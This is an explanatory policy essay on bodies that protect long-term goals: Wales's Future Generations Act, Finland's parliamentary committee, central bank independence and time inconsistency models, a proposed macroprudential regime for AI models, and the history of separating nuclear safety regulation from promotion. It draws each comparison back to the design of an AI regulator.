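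The best-known decision linked to the Act came in 2019, when the Welsh Government dropped a plan to spend £1.4 billion on 22.5 kilometres of motorway around Newport. Howe had argued that the road was incompatible with the Act and that the money would do more good in public transport, since a quarter of Welsh families have no car. Averchenkova and colleagues report that the first minister publicly called the Act instrumental in the decision. His statement is good evidence that the Act mattered, but the cost of the road may also have influenced the decision. Several witnesses told the Senedd committee that it is hard to prove the Act caused any particular policy.

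### Has the Welsh Act worked?

The Auditor General's 2025 report found that the Act was influencing long-term planning and everyday decisions, but "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some bodies had given the Act little or no explicit thought, and the Auditor General said the health system in particular had more to do. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet its seven goals, though he thought public bodies were getting better at applying the Act.

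The committee reached a similar view in March 2026. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) announced its finding that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking. The main failure was in prevention. Walker and the Auditor General had both asked the government to do more to support preventive spending, which Walker wanted ring-fenced and the Auditor General wanted to support more loosely. The government rejected both recommendations, arguing that ring-fencing would reduce institutions' control over their budgets and that prevention should influence every decision anyway. The committee did not accept this. If the same principle applies equally to all spending, a finance director has no particular reason to protect any of it when money runs short.

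Public involvement went little better. Nearly 350 members of the public took part in the committee's discussions, and few of them had heard of the Act. Participants liked its aims once someone explained them, but many described consultations as token exercises. The Caerphilly Observer quotes Mick Antoniw, a former counsel general who sat on the committee, warning that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise". He traced the problem to the Act's origins as a sustainability bill whose central term nobody could define.

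The Act has also done little in legal disputes. Environmental groups told the committee that nobody had used it successfully to challenge a public body's decision, and a food charity described failed attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar, thought that courts could enforce some of the Act's duties, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But these duties concern procedure, so a judge would have much more scope to ask whether a council had considered the long term than whether it had chosen well.

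The committee recommended that the government formed after the May 2026 election strengthen accountability. It also asked that government to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges and having the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner. Health bodies and some others opposed stricter enforcement because they feared that mere compliance would replace cooperation. The committee asked the new government to produce draft findings from its own review by June 2027.

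AI has so far been a small part of this work. *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), from the commissioner's office, Future Generations Cymru, names AI as one focus of Walker's mission for a "well-being economy". The Act could reach further, because the councils and health boards it covers buy software. A Welsh council that wanted the model in the example for its schools would already have to weigh the long-term effects on pupils, but the company selling it would have no such duty.

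### Finland's committee

Finland gave the task to members of parliament. Its Committee for the Future began in 1993 as a temporary body to respond to a government report on the country's prospects after a severe economic crisis. Parliament made the committee permanent in 2000 and wrote it into the parliamentary rules of procedure. The parties choose its 17 members by negotiation, as they do for other committees. It also has four permanent officials and a research budget of about €70,000 a year.

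Once in each parliamentary term the government publishes a Report on the Future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The reply tends to appear late in the term, when the government has little time left to act on it. The committee can add resolutions to the reply that bind the government if parliament passes them, but it rarely proposes specific ones that challenge the government, probably because it works by consensus. It also assesses new technologies and advises other committees, but it has no direct part in making laws.

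Rose and Hoffmann describe the committee's influence on particular decisions as indirect and weak. They see more effect on its members, two of whom later became prime minister. The committee has also given democratic backing to a much larger system, in which ministries, universities and outside experts prepare long-term scenarios. Civil servants publish some of this work shortly before elections so that parties can use it in their programmes, and a further list of issues comes out in time for the coalition talks afterwards.

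Of the four bodies, Finland's has the clearest record on AI. Its project reports have covered AI, humanoid robots and digital ethics. Ministries sometimes take such reports into account, but few other people read them. The current government's scenarios for 2045 include one called "A World of Tech Giants". In the example, the committee could have warned years ahead that pupils might come to depend on AI, but it could not have delayed the model.

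### Does strength lead to abolition?

Israel, Hungary and Finland suggest that politicians abolish bodies strong enough to obstruct them and keep those too weak to matter. Rose's comparison of 25 bodies offers a rough test of this. He scored each body out of 21, based on the instruments it could use, the stages of policymaking and branches of government it could reach, and the strength of its legal basis.

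Nine of the 25 bodies have ended. They include the two with the highest scores, the original Hungarian ombudsman and the Israeli commissioner, and the four with the lowest. Of the 19 bodies in between, 16 survive, so those of moderate strength did best.

Chance could explain part of this. If the nine bodies that ended had been chosen at random, they would have included both of the strongest about 12 percent of the time and all four of the weakest about 1 percent of the time. The evidence that very weak bodies disappear is therefore better than the evidence that very strong ones do, but the 1 percent figure makes it look stronger than it is, because the four weakest were singled out after their fate was known. The bodies also ended for different reasons. Wales had a weak Commissioner for Sustainable Futures from 2011 to 2015, but only as a stopgap until it created the stronger office. In France,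 members of a council for future generations protested at their lack of influence.

It is hard to tell how much an office's strength contributed to its fate. Hungary's ombudsman lost its independence when a new government with a two-thirds majority rewrote the constitution, so a weaker office might have fared no better. Israel's commissioner worked in a volatile parliament and depended on a law that any majority could change. Both offices also centred on one person. They were independent guardians, a type of which four of nine survive, compared with eight of ten councils made up of groups such as employers, unions and environmental organisations. Rose suggests that the councils' roots in many parts of society help to keep them stable. An AI council built the same way would presumably give seats to the companies whose products it discussed.

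Wales's commissioner is a counterexample, since it can force public bodies to explain themselves and has lasted a decade. Averchenkova and colleagues call it the only surviving body with "hard" powers, meaning powers that prevent politicians from ignoring its views. Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development seems to have hard powers too, since the government must give reasons when it rejects the council's recommendations, and it has existed since 1997. Neither can hold up a bill as Shoham could or suspend a regulation as Fülöp could. Politicians may tolerate a duty to explain much more readily than a delay, but with two cases on each side, this is only a plausible guess.

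Survival is also a poor measure of success. Rose's study counts Malta's five-member Guardian of Future Generations as a survivor, but all its members resigned in April 2015 because they lacked the resources to do their job, and the government did not fill the seats until December 2016. The Guardian now has €70,000 a year, and Rose and Hoffmann consider its role largely symbolic. Israel's commissioner lasted one term but probably changed more laws.

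Rose's sample excludes most regional bodies and any he could not study in English, French or German, and he measured formal powers but not money or actual influence. He also wrote the atlas's accounts of individual bodies, so the two works are not independent checks on each other. Averchenkova and colleagues describe commissions in five traditional kingdoms in Cameroon that a search like his would miss. The commissions serve perhaps 60,000 to 80,000 people and have no dedicated budgets.

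### Advice for designers

Averchenkova and colleagues base their design advice on existing research and seven anonymous interviews with practitioners, researchers and advocates. They recommend a mandate set in law that is broad enough to cover the whole of government but distinct from the mandates of other bodies, such as a children's commissioner. They suggest considering several members instead of one, so that the institution does not depend on one person's popularity. They also favour open appointments, regular public participation and periodic reviews of the body's design. Governments would have to consider the body's advice at critical stages of policymaking and publish their reasons if they reject it.

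Interviewees most often said that support from several parties protects such a body. That seems right, but Hungary's ombudsman had nearly unanimous support in 2007 and lost its independence four years later, despite legal protection. At most, these safeguards make abolition politically harder, and a government with a large enough majority can still go through with it.

The report also suggests starting with a small budget and increasing it over time, to avoid provoking opposition. But the increase may never come, as happened in Malta. The advice is even harder for an AI regulator to follow, because assessing a frontier model requires expensive staff and computing from the first day.

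The United Nations has since given the idea some international backing with its 2024 Declaration on Future Generations, which the Welsh commissioner's team helped to shape. The declaration does not legally bind governments, but campaigners can cite it. One California county has endorsed it and plans to appoint a local representative for future generations. Passing a law may not be enough to create a working institution, however. The Balearic Islands passed a law in 2023 that called for a future generations commission, but the commission still did not exist by the time of the International IDEA report.

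Slow results are another difficulty. One interviewee said the Welsh commissioner's impact took at least eight years to become measurable, which is longer than any of the electoral terms involved. A regulator that delayed an AI model to protect schoolchildren would probably have to wait even longer to show results.

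## What do central banks show about delegating a long-term goal?

Central banks are the best-known bodies that politicians have given a long-term goal. A central bank influences interest rates and the amount of money in the economy. Since the early 1990s, many governments have told their central banks to keep prices stable and let them decide how. Unlike the commissioners in Israel and Wales, a central bank makes the final decision. Economists also have an unusually exact argument for that independence, and the argument would hold even if ministers cared about the future as much as they should.

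### Why sensible governments break promises

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the argument with a flood plain. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses there, because protecting them would cost too much, so it announces that it will build no dams. But once the houses exist, protecting them costs less than letting them flood. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Governments face a similar temptation with patents. Once someone has invented a drug, the public gains most if anyone can copy it, but inventors who expected that would have little reason to invent.

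Both are cases of time inconsistency, and Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness does not cause it. The policymaker in their model considers how each decision affects the whole future. But people act on what they expect the policymaker to do, and by the time the policymaker decides, it is too late to influence those actions. Electing more far-sighted politicians would therefore not solve the problem.

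An ordinary law can sometimes hold a government to a long-term goal. Legislators can ban building on flood plains, and patent law fixes the length of a patent in advance. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the two economists also thought a compulsory delay between a decision and its taking effect might help. In practice such rules have to be simple, which makes it hard to respond to events nobody foresaw.

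### The inflation model

Governments face the same temptation with inflation. Kydland and Prescott described it in terms of unemployment, as did Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*. A common version uses output, the amount that an economy produces:

*y* = *y*ₙ + *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here *y* is output, *y*ₙ is its normal level, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages. If prices rise faster than people expected, labor becomes cheaper for firms in real terms, so they hire more workers and produce more. *b* measures how strongly output responds to unexpected inflation.

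The government tries to minimize society's loss:

½λ(*y* − *y*ₙ − *k*)² + ½π²

The first term is the cost of missing an output target that lies *k* percent above normal, and the second is the cost of inflation. The weight λ measures how much society cares about output relative to inflation. Barro and Gordon explain that society might want output above the normal level because income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for everyone.

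The government chooses inflation after people have agreed on wages, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. It raises inflation until the gain from a little more output equals the cost of a little more inflation. Mathematically, the derivative of the loss with respect to π is then zero:

λ*b*[*b*(π − πᵉ) − *k*] + π = 0

But people understand how the government decides, so they expect exactly the inflation that it will choose. With πᵉ equal to π, the surprise disappears, which leaves:

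π = λ*bk*

Output is then at its normal level, as it would have been without inflation. Suppose *b* is 1 and *k* is 4, so that society wants output to be 4 percent above normal. Inflation is 2 percent if λ is 0.5 and 0.4 percent if λ is 0.1. A government that cares more about output therefore gets higher inflation without any gain in output.

Society is better off if the government promises zero inflation and keeps its promise than if it makes no promise. With λ at 0.5, a kept promise reduces society's loss from 6 to 4. But if people believe the promise, the government can reduce the loss further, to about 2.7, by breaking it and letting inflation rise to 1.3 percent. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, find the same ranking in a slightly different model.

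They also ask whether concern for its reputation would make a government keep its promise. In their example, a government that breaks its word gains immediately, but people distrust it in the next period and expect high inflation. This cost is as large as the gain, but the government discounts it because it comes later. Fear of distrust is therefore too weak to hold inflation at zero, though it can keep inflation lower than it would be with no promise. The more the government discounts the future, the higher inflation goes. A government that expects to lose the next election presumably discounts heavily.

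### Choosing a strict banker, or penalizing an ordinary one

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) suggested giving the decision to a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example, a society with a λ of 0.5 would appoint a banker with a λ of 0.1. Inflation would fall from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, and average output would stay the same.

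The disadvantage appears when something unexpected happens. Suppose oil prices jump after people have agreed on wages, and output will fall 3 percent below normal unless the central bank lets inflation rise. A conservative banker lets inflation rise less, so output falls further. The table shows the results and those of an alternative proposed by the economist Carl Walsh.

| Who decides | Average inflation | Inflation after the oil shock | Output after the oil shock |
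|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's priorities (λ = 0.5) | 2% | 3% | 2% below normal |
| Conservative banker (λ = 0.1) | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.7% below normal |
| Banker with society's priorities and Walsh's contract | 0% | 1% | 2% below normal |

Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. In this example, society does better with the conservative banker unless the typical shock (one standard deviation) is above about 6.6 percent of output, which would be much bigger than the shocks behind most recessions.

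*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) avoids this trade-off by tying the banker's rewards to inflation. In the example, the contract would add 2 to the banker's loss for each percentage point of inflation, which cancels the temptation to inflate. Average inflation falls to zero, and the banker still responds to the oil shock as society would want. Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a government could get the same result by giving the bank an inflation target below the rate the government wants.

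The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew extensively on this theory. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, judged New Zealand's system the closest to a performance contract because it had clear procedures for setting targets and holding the bank to account. New Zealand's 1989 law allowed the government to dismiss a governor who performed badly against the agreed target.

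Later theory offers a compromise in which the law caps inflation and the bank decides freely below the cap. The cap should be tight if the temptation to inflate is strong, and looser if the bank knows important things the public cannot observe. An AI regulator that tests unreleased models would know many such things, which is an argument for giving it some discretion.

All these designs assume that politicians will leave the banker and the contract alone. A minister tempted to create inflation will also be tempted to dismiss a banker who refuses. Delegation helps because dismissing a banker is slower and more visible than changing interest rates, but it doesn't remove the temptation. President Trump's attempt to dismiss a governor of the US Federal Reserve, the subject of *Trump v. Cook*, is a recent example.

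### An illustrative AI example

A safety rule for AI could fail for the same reason as the promise about the flood plain. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose the law requires a developer to do some safety work before it releases a model. For the model that schools want to buy, this might mean studying a group of pupils and fixing any problems the study finds. The work costs the developer 5. If the developer skips it, the model will cause an expected harm of 15. Blocking the finished model would make society lose 20, because schools and offices would go without a useful product, and the developer would lose much more than 5.

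The best outcome is for the developer to do the work, at a cost of 5. But suppose it skips the work and asks to release the model. A government deciding at that moment compares a harm of 15 with a loss of 20 and waives the rule. Taken by itself, this decision is correct, but the developer can predict it and so has no reason to do the work. Society then suffers a harm of 15 that it could have avoided at a cost of 5.

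Now suppose the decision belongs to a body that counts each unit of harm one and a half times. It values the harm at 22.5, which is more than 20, so it would block the model. The developer expects this and does the work, which reduces the harm from 15 to 5, so the body doesn't need to block the model.

Like a conservative central banker, such a body makes mistakes when things go wrong that nobody could have prevented. Suppose the developer does the work but it sometimes fails, leaving the harm of 15. The strict body still blocks the model, even though releasing it would be better for society. The expected loss is now 5 plus 20 times the chance of failure, which is less than 15 as long as the work fails less than half of the time. If researchers have little idea how to prevent a harm, a strict body may therefore do worse than a lenient government, because it mostly blocks models that their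 developers could not have fixed.

A legislature might get the same result without a strict body by fining any developer that skips the work. A fine well above 5 would be enough. The government would have less reason to waive a fine than a block, because a fine transfers money to the treasury and deprives nobody of the model. Or the legislature could require six months to pass before any waiver takes effect, following Kydland and Prescott's idea of a compulsory delay. A developer counting on a waiver would then lose half a year of sales.

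This problem occurs in bank regulation, which Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* uses as one of three main examples, alongside monetary policy and taxation. A government may promise to let reckless banks fail, but once one is failing, a rescue may be the cheapest way to protect everyone else. Bankers who expect a rescue take more risks. An AI developer might likewise try to become indispensable, since blocking a model does more harm as more schools and offices depend on it.

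### Do independent central banks lower inflation?

The best-known evidence is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. It scored each central bank's independence by averaging two earlier indexes, both based on the laws governing the banks. Countries with more independent banks had lower and steadier inflation. Prices rose by about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, whose banks scored highest, and by more than 7 percent a year in New Zealand and Spain, whose banks scored lowest.

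Alesina and Summers found little evidence that central bank independence affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. This fits Rogoff's model, in which a strict central banker reduces inflation without reducing average output. The model also predicts larger swings in employment when shocks are large, but the study found little sign of those either.

In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored how independent central banks were by law in 72 countries. They found that legal independence went with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was higher if governments replaced the bank's governor more often. Christopher Crowe and Ellen Meade later tested the same data for the 1980s and a new measure for a more recent period. In VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency*, they report a "puzzlingly weak or non-existent relationship"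 between independence and inflation.

One possible reason is that laws are a poor guide to how much freedom a central bank has in practice. *The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, gives the example of Japan. Until the 1990s the Bank of Japan was, by law, one of the least independent central banks in the world, yet it kept prices stable. The paper concludes that legal independence predicts little about inflation, and that governments should concentrate on transparency and accountability.

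But the Mercatus Center also argues that the Bank of Japan was much more independent in practice than on paper. If so, Japan gives us reason to distrust statutes as a measure of independence, but not to doubt that independence is useful. Carola Binder's 2018 research supports this reading. She used written accounts of events instead of legal scores, and found that about a tenth of central banks faced political pressure on average and that such pressure was associated with higher inflation.

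Even a strong correlation would leave the cause uncertain. German voters remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s and might have punished any government that let prices rise, even if the central bank had not been independent. Public dislike of inflation could explain both the bank's independence and the stable prices. Adam Posen made an argument of this kind in a 1993 paper subtitled "there is no institutional fix for politics". Causation could also run in reverse, since governments may find it easier to give up control over money when inflation is already low. Walsh acknowledges in his survey *Central bank independence* (2005) that the correlations may not be causal.

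The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) raises two further problems. Researchers have to turn legal wording into numerical scores, and others have questioned their methods. Some studies also combine years of fixed and floating exchange rates. A country that fixes its exchange rate has little freedom to choose its inflation rate, so its central bank's legal status matters less. The period that Alesina and Summers studied includes both systems.

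*When Does Policy Reform Work* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. It finds that inflation fell after central bank reforms mainly where the political system placed moderate limits on politicians. Leaders under weak limits could ignore the reform, and countries with strong limits already had fairly good policy. The paper also finds some evidence that government spending rose where the reforms worked, perhaps because politicians looked for another way to get what they wanted. Similarly, a government that could no longer waive an AI regulator's safety rules might start subsidizing the same models.

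The evidence makes it plausible that central bank independence reduces inflation in some countries, with little sign that it slows growth or reduces employment. The evidence gives much less reason to think that passing a law granting independence is enough. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations also had strong legal protection, until a government with enough votes rewrote the constitution.

Other policies can also leave an independent body with few real choices. In the 2026 speech *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, Schnabel warns that if public debt is very high, raising interest rates to control inflation may endanger the government's finances, and that if the financial system is fragile, a central bank may have to put financial stability ahead of stable prices. An AI regulator could face a similar problem if the government had replaced most of its clerks with a model.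 The regulator would still have the legal power to withdraw the model, but doing so would stop pensions from being paid.

### What a numerical target adds

A target makes it easy to see when a central bank is failing. The British government sets an inflation target of 2 percent and leaves the Bank of England to decide how to meet it. If inflation goes more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why inflation missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it and how long that will take. If inflation is still out of range three months later, the governor must write again. The governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), reported that inflation peaked at 3.8 percent from July to September 2025, above the 3 percent threshold for a letter.

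The main advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide to demand an explanation. In Wales, by contrast, the Future Generations Commissioner must decide to open a review and then find the money for it.

The letter is a weak sanction. Inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, and Bailey kept his job. This may have been fair, because energy prices caused much of the rise and the Bank does not control them. A missed target doesn't show who was at fault, so someone has to judge the explanation. Bailey (2026) argues in *The institutional form of independent central banks* that the authority of such banks rests on more than expertise and that they must remain accountable within a democracy. In extreme circumstances, the Treasury can override the Bank's interest rate decisions.

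### When the goal has no number

Most central banks have a second goal, financial stability, which means preventing banking crises and similar breakdowns. This goal resembles AI regulation more closely than controlling inflation does. In his speech *Central bank independence*, Bailey (2026) calls the delegation of financial stability "a less robust contract" than the delegation of monetary policy.

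He gives several reasons. Financial stability is the absence of something that could go wrong in many ways, so no single number can express it. Success "comes when nothing happens". A central bank pursues stability with many separate rules, and the firms each rule affects lobby against it. The pressure is strongest when officials supervise individual firms and tell them to do things they would not choose to do. The rules also overlap with laws and other departments' policies, which gives ministers more reasons to get involved.

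Lobbying also increases as people forget the last crisis. In Bailey's view, financial stability gets too little attention in good years, which are the best time to build up defenses, and a surge of it after a crash. AI policy may follow the same pattern. Australia announced its AI regulator after a break-in at a government website, and a harm that never produces such an incident might never get that attention.

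AI regulation lacks most of what makes monetary policy easy to delegate. Statisticians publish an inflation rate every month, but nobody publishes an agreed index of harm from AI. A central bank relies mainly on one interest rate, while an AI regulator might order a test, restrict a feature, delay a release or recall a model. A change in interest rates has most of its effect on inflation within about two years, but a regulator that allowed a model in primary schools might wait twenty years to learn how it had affected the pupils as adults.

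The downsides of strictness differ even more. In the inflation model, a strict banker does society no harm on average, because output returns to its normal level anyway. Bailey notes that economists still believe there is no long-run trade-off between inflation and output. Delaying a useful AI model, however, causes a lasting loss. The illustrative example avoids this loss only because the developer responds to the threat by doing the work, so no delay is necessary.

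An AI regulator's decisions would also benefit some people at the expense of others. Interest rates affect savers and borrowers differently too, but Bailey thinks the private interests at stake in monetary policy are less sharply defined than those in financial regulation. If a regulator delays the model in the example, the company loses sales and some pupils lose a good tutor, while others may keep a skill. Many people would want elected politicians to make that choice, and Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has proposed tests for delegation that would leave major choices of this kind to them.

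Bailey suggests the value of money as a single idea that covers both of a central bank's goals. Stable prices preserve what money can buy, and stable banks ensure that a pound in one account is worth the same as a pound in another. He admits that this idea may not cover everything a financial system has to do. As a governor, he also has an interest in stronger independence for central banks. Still, his suggestion shows how much a common standard matters to him, and AI regulators have no standard as simple.

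### Borrowing from bank regulation

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators adopted international rules called Basel III, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Some of the rules are *macroprudential*, meaning they deal with risks building up across the whole financial system. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a similar system for the AI models that developers use inside their own companies. A riskier model would need larger "buffers", such as more testing, tighter isolation from networks and slower deployment.

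Mehta would calculate the buffers from three measures. The first multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many people and systems it can affect. The second counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent experts and to those with full access. Mehta provisionally counts an hour of testing through the ordinary interface as a fifth of an hour with full access. The third records how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

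The buffers would also grow when AI capabilities across the industry were advancing unusually fast. Mehta proposes a public index of that speed, modeled on a measure of credit growth that bank regulators use. Officials could depart from the index but would have to explain their decisions with reference to it. This requirement would work somewhat like the Bank of England's open letter, in which an official must also explain decisions in light of a published number.

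Companies would have a strong incentive to improve their numbers without making their models safer. Banks have improved theirs by choosing favorable assumptions when they calculate their own risks. Basel regulators responded with a rule that a bank's own calculation cannot put its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard method. Mehta would give AI regulators similar standard tables, make companies publish both their own figures and the standard ones, and let outsiders audit them.

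Mehta concedes that the comparison with banking fails in several ways. AI models have no equivalent of the balance sheet that an auditor can check at a bank. No market continually reprices the risk of a dangerous model, as investors do for a bank. AI capabilities can change within weeks, while credit cycles last for years. A central bank can lend to commercial banks in a panic, but nobody has a comparable way to contain a misaligned AI system that has already spread. Mehta also acknowledges the objection that ratios and tiers built on rough estimates could give false assurance. Mehta replies that pilot exercises should test the measures before anyone relies on them, but the paper reports no experiments.

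None of the three measures would detect a slow loss of skill among schoolchildren. A model could pass every test of safe behavior and still do too much of pupils' thinking for them. To detect this, a government could use the yearly AI-free school tests described earlier. If results fell by more than a set amount, the regulator would have to explain why to parliament. The fall might have other causes, such as a shortage of teachers, so the number alone should not decide whether to withdraw the model. But parliament would get an explanation while the pupils were still in school.

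## What do nuclear regulators show about separating safety from promotion?

Nuclear power has the longest record of a dual mandate. For twenty years a single US agency both promoted it and regulated its safety, and in Japan one ministry did both until the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Both countries then separated the two roles. Since 2024 the United States has partly reversed that separation, because many politicians in both parties think a regulator concerned only with safety blocks too much.

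### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to run the nuclear weapons program. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors and told the AEC both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these two jobs "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency. They wrote as historians at the agency that replaced the AEC, so they may be harder on the AEC than on its successor.

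The AEC's leaders cared about safety because they knew one bad accident could ruin the industry. But they also feared losing what Commissioner Thomas Murray called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, and American utilities were slow to invest because they expected no quick profits. A congressional committee kept threatening to make the AEC build plants itself, so the AEC badly needed to show that private companies were building reactors. According to Walker and Wellock, AEC officials found it easier to assume that the safety problems would be solved than that companies would build the reactors.

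In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type that engineers knew little about, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it lacked the information to say the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC refused to show the report to Michigan's governor. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company answer the safety questions before running the reactor. One of the three said that waiting for the answers "might delay a very important program". The reactor opened, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

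Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisory committee permanent and requiring the AEC to publish the committee's reports and to hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because the same bill gave reactor owners $500 million of government accident insurance.

A more serious problem appeared in the late 1960s, when utilities were ordering much larger reactors and engineers realized that a melting core might break through the containment building. Safety now depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had properly tested, yet the AEC moved money from testing them to its breeder reactor program. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor with a broken pipe and a core 9 inches long (a real one measured 144 inches). About 90 percent of the water escaped through the broken pipe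 without reaching the core.

The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to hide the result from the public and even from the congressional committee, partly because it was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. It then issued interim rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. When the news came out, the AEC had to hold 135 days of hearings, which revealed that its own experts disagreed about the rules. Walker and Wellock think the AEC's haste made the critics' accusations more believable.

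The AEC did better on radiation, perhaps because independent scientists had set the standard. Their committees recommended dose limits, and from 1961 the AEC's rules capped the average dose for large populations at 0.17 rem a year. (A rem is a unit for the biological effect of radiation.) The committees added this limit to protect children not yet conceived from genetic harm. The AEC was mainly interested in promotion, but it adopted the limit, probably because experts had given it a specific number.

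It was less helpful where the law did not cover a harm. Nuclear plants released warm water that could harm fish, but the AEC refused to regulate this because the 1954 law covered only radiation, and the courts agreed. The AEC also opposed bills to widen its authority unless coal plants faced the same rules, because it feared nuclear power would become less competitive. A regulator whose law mentioned only catastrophic AI risks could similarly refuse to consider the pupils in the earlier example because the law did not cover them.

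### The split of 1974

Congressional staff had considered separating the AEC's regulatory and promotional jobs after the Detroit dispute, but advised against it because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit qualified people. By the early 1970s a critic had compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The industry was also unhappy, as licensing had slowed. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. After the 1973 oil embargo, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster.

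President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission's two successors began work the following January, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a research administration that later became part of the Department of Energy took over development.

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Confusing instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, even though it was working. About half of the core melted, but the containment held and very little radiation escaped. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had connected the reports. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's old promotional philosophy still influenced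 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The NRC then tightened operator training, placed at least two inspectors at each plant and set up an office to study operating data. The accident seems to have changed its practices more than the new mandate had. But separation did remove one way that warnings could be ignored. Walker and Wellock note that the NRC made the final decisions on safety, whereas the AEC's regulatory staff had worked under commissioners who were also responsible for development.

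### Article 8 and the Fukushima disaster

Separating nuclear safety regulation from promotion became a rule of international law after the accident at Three Mile Island and the far worse one at Chernobyl in 1986. Experts drafted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in response to both, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2024), and governments adopted it in June 1994. Article 8, reprinted by the Red Cross federation IFRC (2020), requires each country to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It does not require the regulator to be outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Governments enforce the convention mainly by reviewing one another's reports every few years.

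Japan joined the convention but later put its main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), inside the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulatory and promotional jobs during their careers. A second body outside the ministry, the Nuclear Safety Commission, checked NISA's work. In 2007 a visiting IAEA team judged NISA effectively independent, though it suggested the law could make this clearer.

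On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulator, NISA, and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators had ordered measures against the loss of large parts of a plant. NISA never passed these on to TEPCO, and the commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

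These findings support separation, but the report also describes how the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry, told power companies that they need not plan for a long loss of power and then asked them to write the justification. Moving NISA out of the ministry might therefore have achieved little if its officials had continued to rely on the companies in the same way.

In September 2012 a single Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both bodies. The purpose of its founding law is to protect people's lives, health and property, the environment and national security, and the law does not mention the industry's growth. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with parliament's consent. The authority is formally part of the environment ministry but makes its own decisions, and a "no-return rule" restricts transfers of its staff to ministries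 that promote nuclear power. The authority can also make old plants meet new standards.

The new authority has been willing to rule against operators. Japan had 54 reactors before the disaster, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In 2021 the authority stopped TEPCO from moving fuel at its largest plant because of security failures. In 2024, in its first rejection under the new standards, it turned down a reactor at Tsuruga because the owner could not rule out an active fault underneath. These decisions are good evidence of independence but weaker evidence of safety, because major accidents are so rare that a decade without one proves little.

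The authority still faces pressure. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactors' working lives into a law that the industry ministry administers, and some reactors may now run for more than 60 years. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the related rule change because no new scientific finding justified it.

### Offshore drilling and aviation

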